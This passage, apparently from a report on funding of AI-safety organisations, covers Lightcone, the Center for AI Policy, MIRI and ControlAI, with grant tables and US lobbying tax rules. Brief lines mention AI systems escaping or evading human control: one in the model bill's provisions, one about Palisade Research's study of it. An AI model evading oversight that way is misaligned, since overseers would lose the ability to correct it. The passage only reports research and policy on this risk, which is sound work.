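The best evidence on that second step comes from Eli Rose, who had evaluated Lightcone for Open Philanthropy. In a comment that Lightcone Infrastructure reprinted, Rose called LessWrong and the Alignment Forum "strongly positive" for bringing people and knowledge into AI safety. Good Ventures left before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to keep funding Lightcone or how much to give, and Rose was unsure what it would have decided. Good Ventures' reason for leaving was therefore not that its advisers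 had judged LessWrong a failure. Habryka claims that all his former institutional funders still consider Lightcone highly cost-effective, but Rose did not go that far, having no strong view on Lighthaven or the other projects.

Individuals filled part of the gap. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each in 2023, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. The fundraiser that began in late 2024 raised at least $1.6 million. The next one had raised $1,457,155 by June 2026, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), about $57,000 more than Habryka thought Lightcone needed to stay open.

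| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Probably from 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $4.5 million over two years |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | about $3.4 million, half of it later returned |
| From 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $2.96 million over two years |
| 2023 | Buterin and McCaleb | $2 million |
| 2025 | Lighthaven's customers | $3.2 million |
| 2025 | SFF | $1.311 million recommended |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | Public fundraiser | $1.46 million |

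The FTX figure is an estimate based on Lightcone's statements that it repaid $1.7 million and that this was about half of what it had received.

### The Manifest conference and the FTX claim

In June 2024 the people behind Manifold, a website for betting on future events, held their Manifest conference at Lighthaven. That month The Guardian reported that events there had given a platform to people linked to scientific racism, the misuse of science to rank races. The speakers it objected to included Richard Hanania, a political writer who admitted in 2023 to writing racist posts under a pseudonym years earlier, and Jonathan Anomaly, an academic who published a defense of eugenics.

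The same article reported that the administrators of FTX's bankruptcy wanted almost $5 million back, alleging that the money had helped pay for the property. Together, the two stories suggest that a convicted fraudster had bought a meeting place for racists.

But the two stories were largely unrelated. Manifest's organizers chose its speakers, and Lightcone provided the venue. The bankruptcy claim concerned money FTX had paid out before it collapsed. Habryka later wrote that FTX had never given Lightcone money directly for Lighthaven, though it had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. The parties settled for $1.7 million, about a third of what the administrators had sought, so no court decided whose account was right.

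Donors probably didn't subsidize the conference either. In 2024, many organizations that Lightcone already knew paid a price halfway between the cost their event added and the most they were willing to pay. Suppose an event adds $20,000 to Lighthaven's costs and is worth $60,000 to its organizers. They would pay $40,000, leaving $20,000 for the mortgage and other fixed costs. If Manifest had a deal like this, its customers helped support Lightcone.

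Lightcone defends such events by saying it is neutral. Samin, who is part of the AI safety movement, objected to that neutrality, complaining that Lightcone was willing to host people whose work might destroy the world. A commercial hotel could tell both sets of critics that it rents rooms to anyone who pays. Lightcone can't rely entirely on that answer, because it asks donors to support Lighthaven for the conversations that happen there. Habryka guesses that about 1% of the thousand most important conversations in the Bay Area in 2025 took place at its events. If Lightcone takes credit for those conversations, it should also accept some responsibility for the harmful ones.

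The Guardian's report on Manifest is unlikely to have caused Good Ventures' cuts, because Good Ventures had already notified the affected groups when it announced the cuts that June. Moskovitz's complaint about giving a platform to someone he loathed does fit a dispute like the one over Manifest, and earlier events at the venue could have contributed.

### How much Tallinn replaced

Tallinn's help began with the FTX settlement, for which he and SFF's parent organization put up the $1.7 million. He planned to recover $1.29 million by withholding half of any future grants SFF recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld that amount. The remaining $410,000 was in effect a gift. Lightcone still spent about $500,000 on lawyers, and Habryka wrote that the case had taken most of his energy for a year.

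This arrangement greatly reduces the value of SFF's 2025 recommendation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,311,000, of which $500,000 was a matching pledge, payable only as other people donated. After the deduction, Lightcone could expect at most about $656,000 in new money. In its fundraiser, it told donors that SFF would add 12.5 cents to each dollar, up to $325,000, instead of the 25 cents it had applied for. (Those terms imply an original pledge of $650,000, which is $150,000 more than SFF listed.)

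| Compared with | Full recommendation | After the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Donations Lightcone used in 2025, $3.1 million | 42% | 21% |
| Donations it needed for 2026, $2 million | 66% | 33% |
| Open Philanthropy's last award, $1.48 million a year | 89% | 44% |
| Fall in its yearly spending since 2022, $5 million | 26% | 13% |

Even these percentages overstate how much of the lost money SFF replaced. SFF was already one of Lightcone's main funders in 2022, so only an increase in its support could make up for the donors who left. The withheld half benefited Lightcone by paying for the FTX settlement, not for running the website or venue.

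Tallinn's loan for the building may have mattered more than his grants. He provided Lighthaven's mortgage, which included about $3.5 million for renovations. If it also covered the full purchase price, he lent $20 million, and Lightcone's $1 million annual payment is 5% interest. Lightcone found it hard to borrow from banks, even against a building next door that it owned outright, because the banks considered it an unusual borrower. It was also able to postpone the 2024 payment by several months when money was short.

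Unlike a donor, a lender expects the money back. Lightcone paid $2 million in interest in 2025, covering two years, which was more than SFF recommended for it that year. If Tallinn still held the mortgage, he may have received more cash from Lightcone in 2025 than he gave it. He was still taking a risk that few lenders would accept, because if the charity failed, he would own a troubled property remodeled to suit one community.

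Lightcone's closeness to its funder also limits what SFF gives. Lightcone helped build the software SFF uses to allocate grants. Habryka says about half of SFF's evaluators have typically had to withdraw from judging Lightcone, often because they are friends with its staff. In 2025, one of SFF's three panels accounted for 95% of the funding recommended for Lightcone. The withdrawals are a sensible safeguard, but they leave some of the people who know Lightcone best with no say in its funding.

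### Moskovitz and Tallinn on the same platform

In 2026 Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a grant program that uses a version of SFF's S-process to let several donors fund projects together. The list of first-round funders was tentative at launch. Tallinn would put in $10 million if others matched it. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and $10 million over the first year if the first round went well. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them. The Long Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, two pooled funds that make grants to reduce AI risk, would add about $2 million each.

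Tallinn's condition might not have been met without Moskovitz's money. The listed pledges from everyone except Tallinn came to about $14.3 million. Without Moskovitz, the total would have been about $9.3 million, slightly short of the $10 million required, unless the anonymous donors gave more than their minimum. Some of the other money came from funds connected to Habryka. He helps manage the Long Term Future Fund, and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund had become a Lightcone program in 2025.

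Donors rank the projects they want to support or the evaluators whose choices they trust. When two donors want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. If Tallinn has $10 million in the round and Moskovitz has $5 million, a $300,000 project they both want would cost Tallinn $200,000 and Moskovitz $100,000. Donors can't block each other's grants, so if only Tallinn wants the project, it still gets funded and he pays for all of it.

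This arrangement addresses Moskovitz's earlier objections better than the independent endowment he rejected. He keeps control of his money and can leave before the round closes. In 2024 he also wanted other donors to share the work of making and defending decisions, which is easier when several of them fund the same project. But he can't prevent the public from associating him with the platform's other grants.

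By participating, Moskovitz showed that he was willing to work with prominent rationalists when he could choose what his own money paid for. The difference between him and Tallinn is therefore not simply that Tallinn funds rationalist institutions and Moskovitz avoids them. The evaluators at launch included Habryka and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing founded much of the rationalist community. On its website, Lightcone Commons criticizes funders who police their grantees' associations and reputations for the sake of publicity, which is close to what Habryka had accused Good Ventures of doing.

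This evidence is not enough to conclude that the division has disappeared. The list names Moskovitz rather than Good Ventures, and in December 2025 Habryka still believed that Coefficient Giving could not recommend grants to Lightcone. A $5 million pledge is also very small compared with Good Ventures' expected AI giving for 2026. A donor may also use a platform without wanting to support the organization that runs it, just as a company may rent Lighthaven without endorsing LessWrong.

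Even so, Lightcone earns money when donors use the platform. It charges them a 3% fee, and evaluators receive another 2%. At the standard rate, Moskovitz's $5 million would earn Lightcone $150,000. A $20 million round would earn it $600,000, and four such rounds a year would bring in $2.4 million, more than Lightcone needed from donors for 2026. The platform has costs and gives discounts to the largest donors, so its profit would be smaller. But if the platform succeeds, Lightcone could depend less on gifts from anyone, including Tallinn.

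Lightcone Commons has since decided its first-round grants. Its rules raise a question about oversight because donors can give chosen individuals a budget to make grants immediately and alone. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, worried that the field might be returning to the freewheeling grantmaking of 2022 and asked what the platform could do to make it go better. Donors can read most of the evaluators' assessments and follow their debates, so they may discover that they are wrong, but they can also ignore the criticism and pay anyway. The new program adds less independent judgment than independent money, because two of the seven evaluators confirmed for the first round, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, also evaluated grants for SFF in 2025.

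### Whether the infrastructure helps the field

The main argument for funding LessWrong is that it brought people into AI safety. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people who it thought were doing promising work on catastrophic risks, and asked what had influenced or helped them. It scored programs based on the answers, giving more weight to people whose work it considered more important. LessWrong cost $46 per point, compared with $88 for the career advice group 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism, including its forum.

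Only SPARC, a largely volunteer-run program for students, cost less per point than LessWrong, at $9. Good Ventures later stopped supporting both SPARC and LessWrong, the two cheapest sources of influence in Open Philanthropy's own comparison. The comparison covered only a few organizations, chosen partly because their budgets were easy to find.

A second survey, of about 350 people in 2023, gave a less striking result. Habryka divided each program's mentions by its budget and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. He called the exercise an abuse of numbers. The gap is too small to show that either is the better investment.

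Rose thought the surveys were good evidence of benefits, but doubted that they captured harm. Open Philanthropy invited people who were already doing work it valued. It would not have invited someone who found LessWrong's discussions repellent and chose another career, or a congressional aide who read about Manifest and stopped taking AI risk seriously.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has made the most serious argument about that kind of harm. He thinks the outcome for humanity could depend on whether powerful people take AI risk seriously, which could in turn depend on who they associate with the idea. They might listen to distinguished professors such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio but dismiss what he called "nerdy weirdos like many of us". If so, he wrote, it might have been better if LessWrong had never existed. He and his wife still gave Lightcone $10,000,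 because he thought it had high standards of honesty and that its expected effects were good.

At least one client has worried that being associated with Lightcone Infrastructure could hurt its reputation. In October 2025, Lightcone built the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party. The report's team was willing to hire Lightcone but asked it to add a disclaimer to its fundraising post, explaining that they had hired it only for its skill at building websites and did not endorse its other work or philosophy.

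*AI 2027* is evidence to the contrary. Habryka reports that the website received about 10 million page views in 2025 and that the US vice president read the scenario. Less than a year after the Guardian's report, Lightcone's reputation evidently didn't keep the work from reaching people in power. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the scenario appeared under the AI Futures Project's name and many readers may never have heard of Lightcone.

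The evidence that LessWrong helped the AI safety field is much stronger than the evidence that it did damage, but the kind of harm Kokotajlo describes would be hard to detect. Because that harm would fall on AI safety itself, Tallinn's best argument for funding Lightcone is that a large benefit to the field outweighs a speculative harm.

That justification is stronger for keeping LessWrong running than for expanding it. Rose guessed that the value of additional spending falls faster for LessWrong than for many other grantees, perhaps by a factor of three to ten, because users write most of its valuable content. Kokotajlo also expected LessWrong to matter less as more people discussed AI elsewhere. Another donor quoted in Lightcone's post used invented numbers to compare Lightcone with policy work. If Lightcone made ten kinds of AI safety work 20% better, supporting it would be worth twice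 as much as supporting one average kind. But if well-chosen policy work was worth five times the average, the money would be better spent there. On this reasoning, Lightcone suits a donor who is unsure which kind of work matters most, but a donor who is confident about policy should fund advocates directly.

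## The Center for AI Policy: an advocacy group that closed in 2025

The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for binding safety rules on advanced AI. It ran out of money in the spring of 2025, about two years after it started, and laid off most of its staff. Tallinn and others had helped Lightcone survive the loss of its largest funder, but nobody did the same for the center. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI-focused donors fund what a large foundation avoids. SFF had funded the center before, so its politics evidently hadn't put Tallinn off, and several of the donors who refused it in 2025 had no health or housing programs to protect.

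### What the center did in Washington

Four volunteers with no political experience started the center in June 2023. It began hiring professionals that winter and reached its full staff of ten only in January 2025. Jason Green-Lowe, a former product safety lawyer, led it. The members of his government relations staff each had at least ten years' experience in Washington, and they included former aides to a Republican and a Democratic member of Congress.

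The center's main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, first published in April 2024. It would require companies building the most advanced AI systems to have private auditors examine those systems. A small new federal office would check the audits and could block a system's release if it found an audit inadequate. If a system caused a catastrophe, its developer could not escape liability by blaming a smaller business that had built on the system. Groups of victims could sue once their losses reached $1 billion. Wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter. The government could step in immediately if a system was escaping human control.

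Green-Lowe wanted the government to know who owned the chips and to employ people who understood them, so that it could order a pause in AI development later if it chose to. Unlike the groups that publicly campaign for a halt, the center did not ask for a pause. Green-Lowe wrote that raising one with congressional staff drew "blank stares" and ended the meeting.

By May 2025 the center had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and 20 events, including one where student teams from 14 universities demonstrated AI risks on Capitol Hill. Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills, but none of those bills passed, and the center wouldn't name the offices because that would break Washington's conventions. The center was the only listed endorser of a bill to spend $5 million on customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA. A former staff member later wrote that nobody really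 knows how much difference the center made.

Its strategy made this worse. Green-Lowe expected Congress to pass strong rules only after a mass movement formed or an AI disaster shocked the country. The center was meant to have a bill and friendly staffers ready for that moment. A group with this plan has little to show until then, so funders must judge it largely on its people and their standing in Washington.

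### How the money ran out

The Center for AI Policy spent about $1.6 million a year, more than 90% of it on staff. Raising money had been easy in 2024, when several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half, and by May it had about $150,000 left, little more than a month's spending. Green-Lowe appealed to the public, and at least one reader gave $10,000. The center has since estimated that restarting would cost roughly $150,000 a month for at least six months, a total of at least about $900,000.

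Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, all declined to support the Center for AI Policy before it closed. So did JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the blogger Scott Alexander and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The last three refusals are hard to explain by concern about reputational damage to unrelated programs. MIRI argues for an international halt to developing superintelligent AI, so it can hardly have found the center too radical. Alexander had also served as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund a few months earlier, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

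Open Philanthropy gave the fullest explanation, in an email that Green-Lowe published. It praised the center's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes", and it thought the lobbying record was "better than we initially thought" but not strong enough. It also said its bar was especially high for lobbying groups because "heightened sensitivities and less favorable tax treatment" made money for them scarce. These reasons involved quality, reputation and law, and Green-Lowe objected that the email gave no idea how much each had counted.

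Longview told the center that it was doing good work, but that Longview's donors already had more promising opportunities in AI policy than they could fund. One manager at the Long Term Future Fund thought the center was conflating the danger of unreliable software with the danger of AI killing everyone. He feared it would give up honesty to gain influence, which is nearly the opposite of what a cautious foundation would worry about. Green-Lowe responded by pointing to three articles in which the center had written openly about extinction.

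The former staff member thinks the center's own mistakes contributed considerably to its closure. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two members of the founding team left early. After talking to people who knew the funders, the writer gave these failings more weight, but nobody in those conversations thought the center had done more harm than good. In terms of the earlier worked example, funders seem to have doubted the grant's direct value more than they feared a scandal.

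Green-Lowe gives more weight to the departure of one early leader. He wrote that, in his view, this person "lost interest, mostly for private reasons," and that funders relied far too heavily on the departure. He could be wrong about the reasons, but it is plausible that funders gave the departure too much weight. An SFF evaluator told the center that they were "mainly deferring to what DC people told me." If several funders consult the same few people, their refusals reflect only one or two independent judgments, so a second funder gives a good group little extra protection against a mistaken rejection. Talking to one another protects funders from the unilateralist's curse, but it can also spread an unfair judgment.

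### Whether funders are biased against advocacy

Green-Lowe used the closure to argue that AI governance needed more advocates. He estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate and thought the ratio should be reversed, because good proposals accomplish nothing until someone drafts them as bills and persuades legislators to vote for them. His former colleague guessed that about $20 million of the $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5%, paid for direct advocacy, but gave a range of 1% to 15%, partly because funders do not always publish political grants.

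To explain the imbalance, Green-Lowe reviewed the public biographies of grantmakers at five funders, including Open Philanthropy and SFF. He counted someone with a few years of advocacy experience as half a political expert and someone with about a year as 15% of one. This gave him the equivalent of 5 political experts and 19 researchers, and he inferred that grantmakers were paying for the kind of work they knew. The weights are arbitrary, and he left out the outside advisers whom funders consult, arguing that many were junior and easily ignored. Causation could also run the other way, since a funder that has decided to support research will naturally hire researchers.

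His criticism of how funders make decisions is stronger. Green-Lowe had previously run grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants could see in advance how many points each result would earn. AI safety funders gave the center no such targets. Green-Lowe wrote that donors eventually told the center other groups were more cost-effective, but couldn't or wouldn't say which results those groups achieved at lower cost. One grantmaker replied that groups would game any targets, for example by booking hundreds of useless meetings if a funder counted meetings. Green-Lowe would score the quality of the meetings too. That might work for meetings, but a score for readiness in a future crisis would still depend on someone's impression of the staff. With written criteria, the center would at least have known which impression it needed to change.

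A commenter on the center's appeal gave a good reason for outsiders to trust the refusals anyway. Established funders usually know things that small donors don't and have little incentive to criticize a group publicly, so an organization that every major funder has passed over is more likely than average to have a hidden problem. Funders who admired the center but could not pay for it could have said so publicly, as Rose did for Lightcone, and the commenter invited them to. Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted the verdict if anyone had told him whom the center had offended or why its proposals were unrealistic.

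Funders also have reasons other than prejudice to prefer research over advocacy. Muehlhauser wrote in November 2024 that most of Open Philanthropy's funding in the field had gone to developing talent and to basic knowledge, "rather than work that advocates for specific interventions". He said this was because his team did not know how large the risk was, which dangers were worst or what would reduce them. He still thought the leading AI companies needed substantial regulation, and some grantees were already promoting it.

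His caution makes sense if a bad law would be hard to undo, and Congress rarely repeals one. The center's supporters answered that a bill can include an expiry date, and that a donor who expects extremely powerful AI within five years cannot wait for much more research. The choice therefore depends heavily on how soon a donor expects dangerous systems. A donor who is confident about the timing but unsure which law would help might still prefer research, or might fund advocacy for modest measures such as whistleblower protections.

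The other common objection was that a weak group uses up attention that a better one needs. Green-Lowe himself guessed that a typical congressional staffer had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. His colleague thought this attention could grow, and pointed to Representative Bill Foster, who visited the center's student demonstrations and later attended other AI safety events. One congressman's example is weak evidence, but it shows that meeting with one group need not take attention away from another.

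Some commenters suspected conflicts of interest. They noted that many large funders own shares in AI companies, or are close to people who do, and might avoid groups that would slow those companies down. Tallinn is a counterexample, since he supported the center despite being an early investor in the AI company Anthropic.

### What the law allows

Open Philanthropy's remark about taxes concerns limits that apply however tolerant a donor is. The Internal Revenue Code treats 501(c)(3) charities differently from 501(c)(4) social welfare organizations, and the center was a 501(c)(4).

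A charity may lobby, but lobbying cannot be a substantial part of what it does. Because that standard is vague, the tax code lets most charities choose a numerical limit instead: 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their mission each year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity with the center's $1.6 million budget could spend $230,000 on lobbying. At most a quarter of this, $57,500, could go toward urging the public to contact legislators.

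Generally, only attempts to influence particular legislation count as lobbying, so a charity can publish research or teach congressional staff about AI risk without using its lobbying allowance. The center estimated that about 40% of its work would suit a charity, and it was setting one up when it ran out of money. The remaining 60% would have cost close to $1 million a year, four times what a charity of its size could spend on lobbying.

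Private foundations such as Good Ventures face a stricter rule. The code imposes a 20% tax on money that a foundation spends on lobbying, and a much larger penalty if it doesn't correct the violation. A foundation may give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. It may also fund a 501(c)(4)'s charitable work if it monitors how the group spends the grant. Good Ventures could not simply have paid for the center's lobbyists, though Moskovitz and Tuna could have done so with their personal money.

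A 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit in support of its mission, and it may take part in elections if that isn't its main activity. The center endorsed two candidates for Congress, which a charity may not do. But donors can't deduct their gifts to a 501(c)(4). In 2025, an American in the top federal bracket who gave $1 million to a charity could save up to $370,000 in income tax. The same gift to the center saved no income tax, so it could cost the donor 59% more.

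These rules also apply to intermediaries. Manifund, a charity that runs a crowdfunding site, was willing to commit at least $50,000 to the center. The center hoped to raise $400,000 there, but Manifund was unsure it could pass on the full amount because it too has a limited budget for 501(c)(4) groups. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, excludes such groups from its AI recommendations.

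The tax disadvantage matters less to a foreign donor, who loses no deduction if he owes no American income tax. But federal law forbids foreign nationals to give to candidates, parties or political committees, or to spend their own money to influence any federal, state or local election. Tallinn is Estonian, so the ban applies to him unless he is a permanent resident of the United States. He may pay an American group to lobby for a bill, but if that group also works to elect candidates, it must use other people's money for that work, and he may not take part in decisions about that spending. Moskovitz, an American and a major donor to the Democrats, therefore has more freedom than Tallinn to fund election work.

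### What SFF funded instead

SFF supported several other policy advocates in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

| Group | Main work | SFF recommendation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Polling and education of policymakers | $1,635,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Federal policy, especially chip security | $772,000 |
| Encode | Federal and state campaigns | $516,000 |
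| Secure AI Project | AI safety bills in state legislatures | $383,000 |

Together these come to $3.3 million, almost 10% of the round. That figure overstates the funding for advocacy, because the AI Policy Institute is a charity that does a good deal of polling and education. The institute puts its basic 2026 budget at $3.87 million, so SFF's recommendation would cover about 42% of it. The other three groups received about 5% of the round, still twice the 2.5% that the center's former employee guessed for the field as a whole. Secure AI Project also did better than the table suggests. It had already received $520,000 through a speculation grant, a quick award that SFF makes before a round is decided, and could keep the whole amount.

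SFF's support for lobbying was not rising steadily, however. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Inc* lists $1.6 million for the Action Fund in the 2024 round, about twice the 2025 figure. Green-Lowe heard in spring 2025 that SFF would limit its funding of 501(c)(4) groups. If SFF did set such a limit, it still allowed grants to the Action Fund and Encode.

Coefficient Giving has little visible overlap with this list. In October 2023 it gave the Center for AI Safety, the Action Fund's sister charity, about a year of final support (Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant*, 2023). The former employee's search of public grants in 2025 found only one large award from Open Philanthropy to a lobbying group, $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation. That money probably went to the group's charitable affiliate, the Center for Responsible Innovation,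 for which Open Philanthropy lists a $3 million award.

Coefficient Giving does fund a lot of other policy work. A commenter on *Stop donating to AI safety research* named five recipients of large policy-related grants in 2025 that the article had missed, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and Global Shield. The author replied that all five seemed to be charities. A private foundation would fund only charities even if it did not care about its reputation, so SFF's grants to lobbying groups are weaker evidence of Tallinn's reputational freedom than they first appear. Public grant lists may also not show whether Coefficient Giving moved further into direct advocacy in 2026, because funders often leave political grants off them.

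The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) worked on a timetable that would have made a rescue difficult. It expected to announce its 2025 results in August or September and pay the grants up to three months later, but the center had only enough money to last through May. A speculation grant could have come sooner, and one as large as Secure AI Project's would have kept the center open for almost four months, long enough to reach the announcement. SFF could also have afforded to fund a restart, since $900,000 was less than 3% of the total it went on to recommend. The center does not appear among SFF's published 2025 recommendations.

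The most likely explanation is that SFF's evaluators preferred other advocates. One had told the center that there were "more excellent US policy organizations than we had room to fund", and other evaluators thought those groups had changed more policy. Secure AI Project was helping two bills through the California and New York legislatures, both of which became law later in 2025, while the center's bill had no sponsor in Congress.

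The center also didn't need to win over everyone at SFF. Of the $516,000 recommended for Encode, $504,000 came from a single panel of three evaluators, so a group with a few enthusiastic supporters can do well even if most evaluators are lukewarm. A donor with plenty of latitude had money, a quick way to pay it and a record of backing lobbyists, and still let the center close. Good Ventures' sensitivities therefore can't fully explain the closure, though together with the tax rules they left the center dependent on a small number of donors, many of whom seem to have asked the same people for their opinion of it.

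## MIRI and other groups that campaign in public for a halt to AI development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at almost every mental task. The Center for AI Policy asked for less drastic measures but could not raise enough to keep ten people employed. MIRI raised more than $16 million between December 2025 and early 2026. About a tenth came from Tallinn through SFF. The largest gift came from Moskovitz, although the theory of reputational freedom predicts that he would be more reluctant than Tallinn to fund MIRI.

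### From research to a public campaign

For most of its history, MIRI did research. Soares (2015), then its executive director, introduced it to donors as a nonprofit working on the technical obstacles to designing beneficial AI. That remained its main focus until about 2022. *MIRI’s 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) describes a new strategy announced that year and several new teams to carry it out. MIRI (2025) called the change a pivot to "raising an alarm" about the race to superintelligence.

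The main product of the new strategy was a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list, and its endorsers ranged from the economist Ben Bernanke to Steve Bannon. Some journalists called it a must-read and others dismissed it. Producing and promoting the book cost MIRI far more than it earned, and donors in effect covered the difference.

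MIRI now has a communications team of about seven and a governance team that has drafted an international agreement to halt the AI race. Its middle estimate for its 2026 budget was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance.

Some of the outreach would make a cautious foundation nervous. In July 2026 MIRI helped pay for a month-long camp for short-video makers at Lighthaven, described in Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*. One of the camp's two founders was Aella, a blogger and sex worker. Participants had to post a video every day or leave the house, and could choose any subject as long as they avoided cruelty and careless misinformation. Donors who give MIRI general support therefore help pay for videos whose content neither they nor MIRI choose.

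### Who paid for MIRI

| Source | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2016–2020 | about $14.8 million |
| Vitalik Buterin | 2021 | about $15 million |
| About 350 donors | December 2025 | $1.8 million |
| SFF matching grant | December 2025 | $1.6 million |
| Anonymous donor | early 2026 | $2.9 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | early 2026 | $10 million |

The first two figures are rough estimates from Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)*. If they are right, Open Philanthropy was one of MIRI's largest supporters, and its grants ended about four years before MIRI announced the new strategy, so the public campaign can't explain why the grants ended. Open Philanthropy seems to have given no public reason. It might have declined to fund the campaign later, but MIRI gave funders few chances to refuse, because large gifts in 2020 and 2021 had left MIRI with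 enough money to go six years without a fundraiser.

The remaining figures come from MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Moskovitz gave six times as much as SFF, and about 61% of what MIRI raised in those months. The book had been on sale for months by then, so anyone could see what he was funding. He also let MIRI name him at an awkward time, in June 2026, two months after an OpenAI executive had blamed "doomers" for a firebomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

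MIRI credited Moskovitz by name and did not mention Good Ventures. A personal gift spares the foundation's staff the work of evaluating and defending a grant, which addresses Moskovitz's complaint about attention. He made the gift even though, by his own argument about intermediaries, a scandal could hurt the foundation's health, housing and animal programs about as much as if the money had come from Good Ventures.

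### What a matching pledge changes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI in 2025. It lists $1,392,000 of this (87%) as a matching pledge and the other $215,000 as a speculation grant. MIRI told donors that the entire $1.6 million depended on matching. That could be true, because SFF also required matching for some of its speculation grants. Tallinn would match each dollar MIRI raised by December 31, up to the limit.

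By Christmas Eve, donors had given MIRI $514,853. If they had stopped there, Tallinn would have owed only that much, and MIRI would have missed out on about $1.1 million, most of the pledge. Donors gave another $1.29 million in the final week, including $582,427 on the last day.

A match limits the money a donor risks but does little to hide his involvement. MIRI mentioned SFF's grant at the top of its appeal, so the pledge publicized the connection before Tallinn had paid anything. The match does make it harder for a critic to call MIRI one rich man's project, because about 350 other donors gave slightly more in total than he did. Those donors are also a modest check on his judgment, although 62% of their money came from people who had supported MIRI before.

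The match is poor evidence that Tallinn was being cautious, because applicants chose whether to receive money as a match, and SFF's software raised the evaluations of those who did. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute with far less of a reputation for radicalism than MIRI, had 92% of its recommended funding offered as a match. Encode, which lobbies, received none of its funding as a match.

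SFF hopes that matching pledges will make groups more independent, and MIRI did gain 195 new donors, who gave about $685,000. Nobody knows how many of them would have given without the match. Tallinn's $1.6 million would cover only a fifth of MIRI's 2026 budget. The match also left MIRI uncertain for a month about whether it could hire. An outright grant would have left it more dependent on Tallinn but better able to plan.

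Moskovitz's $10 million then made MIRI's funding far less diverse. Still, a donor who has already paid has less power over a group than one who decides each year whether to renew. With its existing reserves, MIRI had enough money for about three years of expected spending, and during that time it could risk offending him.

### ControlAI and other campaigns

ControlAI, a British group founded in October 2023, also wants an international ban on superintelligence. It runs its campaign like a sales department. Staff write to lawmakers who have never heard of the group, brief those who reply, and ask them first to sign a statement and then to speak in public about extinction. ControlAI counts its successes at each step. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that even a recent graduate can be given one of these numbers and told to "make it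 go up". The Center for AI Policy had complained that funders gave it no targets, a problem ControlAI solved by setting its own.

Such numbers are open to the gaming that a grantmaker had warned Green-Lowe about. ControlAI guards against this by counting a lawmaker's public declaration only if it refers to extinction or to preventing superintelligence, which excludes speeches about lost jobs.

It also advertises and pays video makers. Its own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. Its website helps people write to their representatives, and about 30,000 people have sent more than 200,000 messages, or about seven each. The number of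 messages therefore makes the movement look larger than it is.

ControlAI did all this with fewer than 15 staff in 2025, and is asking for $50 million a year. About $16 million of that would go to advertising, which it estimates would be enough to reach a tenth of American adults about 30 times each. It puts the chance of achieving an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million. On those figures, each dollar of the first $50 million adds, on average, about 4.5 times as much to the chance of a ban as each dollar after that. ControlAI says it arrived at these percentages "mostly by gut feeling". The appeal was also posted on LessWrong as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a title that was changed after a reader called it clickbait and asked for the group's record of accurate forecasts.

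It is less clear which donors support ControlAI. The group is a 501(c)(4) in the United States, can't process small donations, and invites individuals to get in touch if they can give at least $100,000, so it must rely on wealthy people who don't need a tax deduction. Neither ControlAI nor PauseAI, which organizes street protests, is among SFF's published 2025 recommendations, although Tallinn would seem an ideal donor to ControlAI. SFF's published grants therefore don't show him supporting the most confrontational groups, but the list covers most of the round rather than all of it, and he may give in other ways.

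SFF recommended $1,133,000 for Palisade Research, most of it as matching funds. Palisade studies how AI systems can evade human control, and its founder, Jeffrey Ladish, now devotes much of his effort to explaining such findings to the public. He appeared in a widely viewed video with Senator Bernie Sanders.

### Communications that Coefficient Giving has funded

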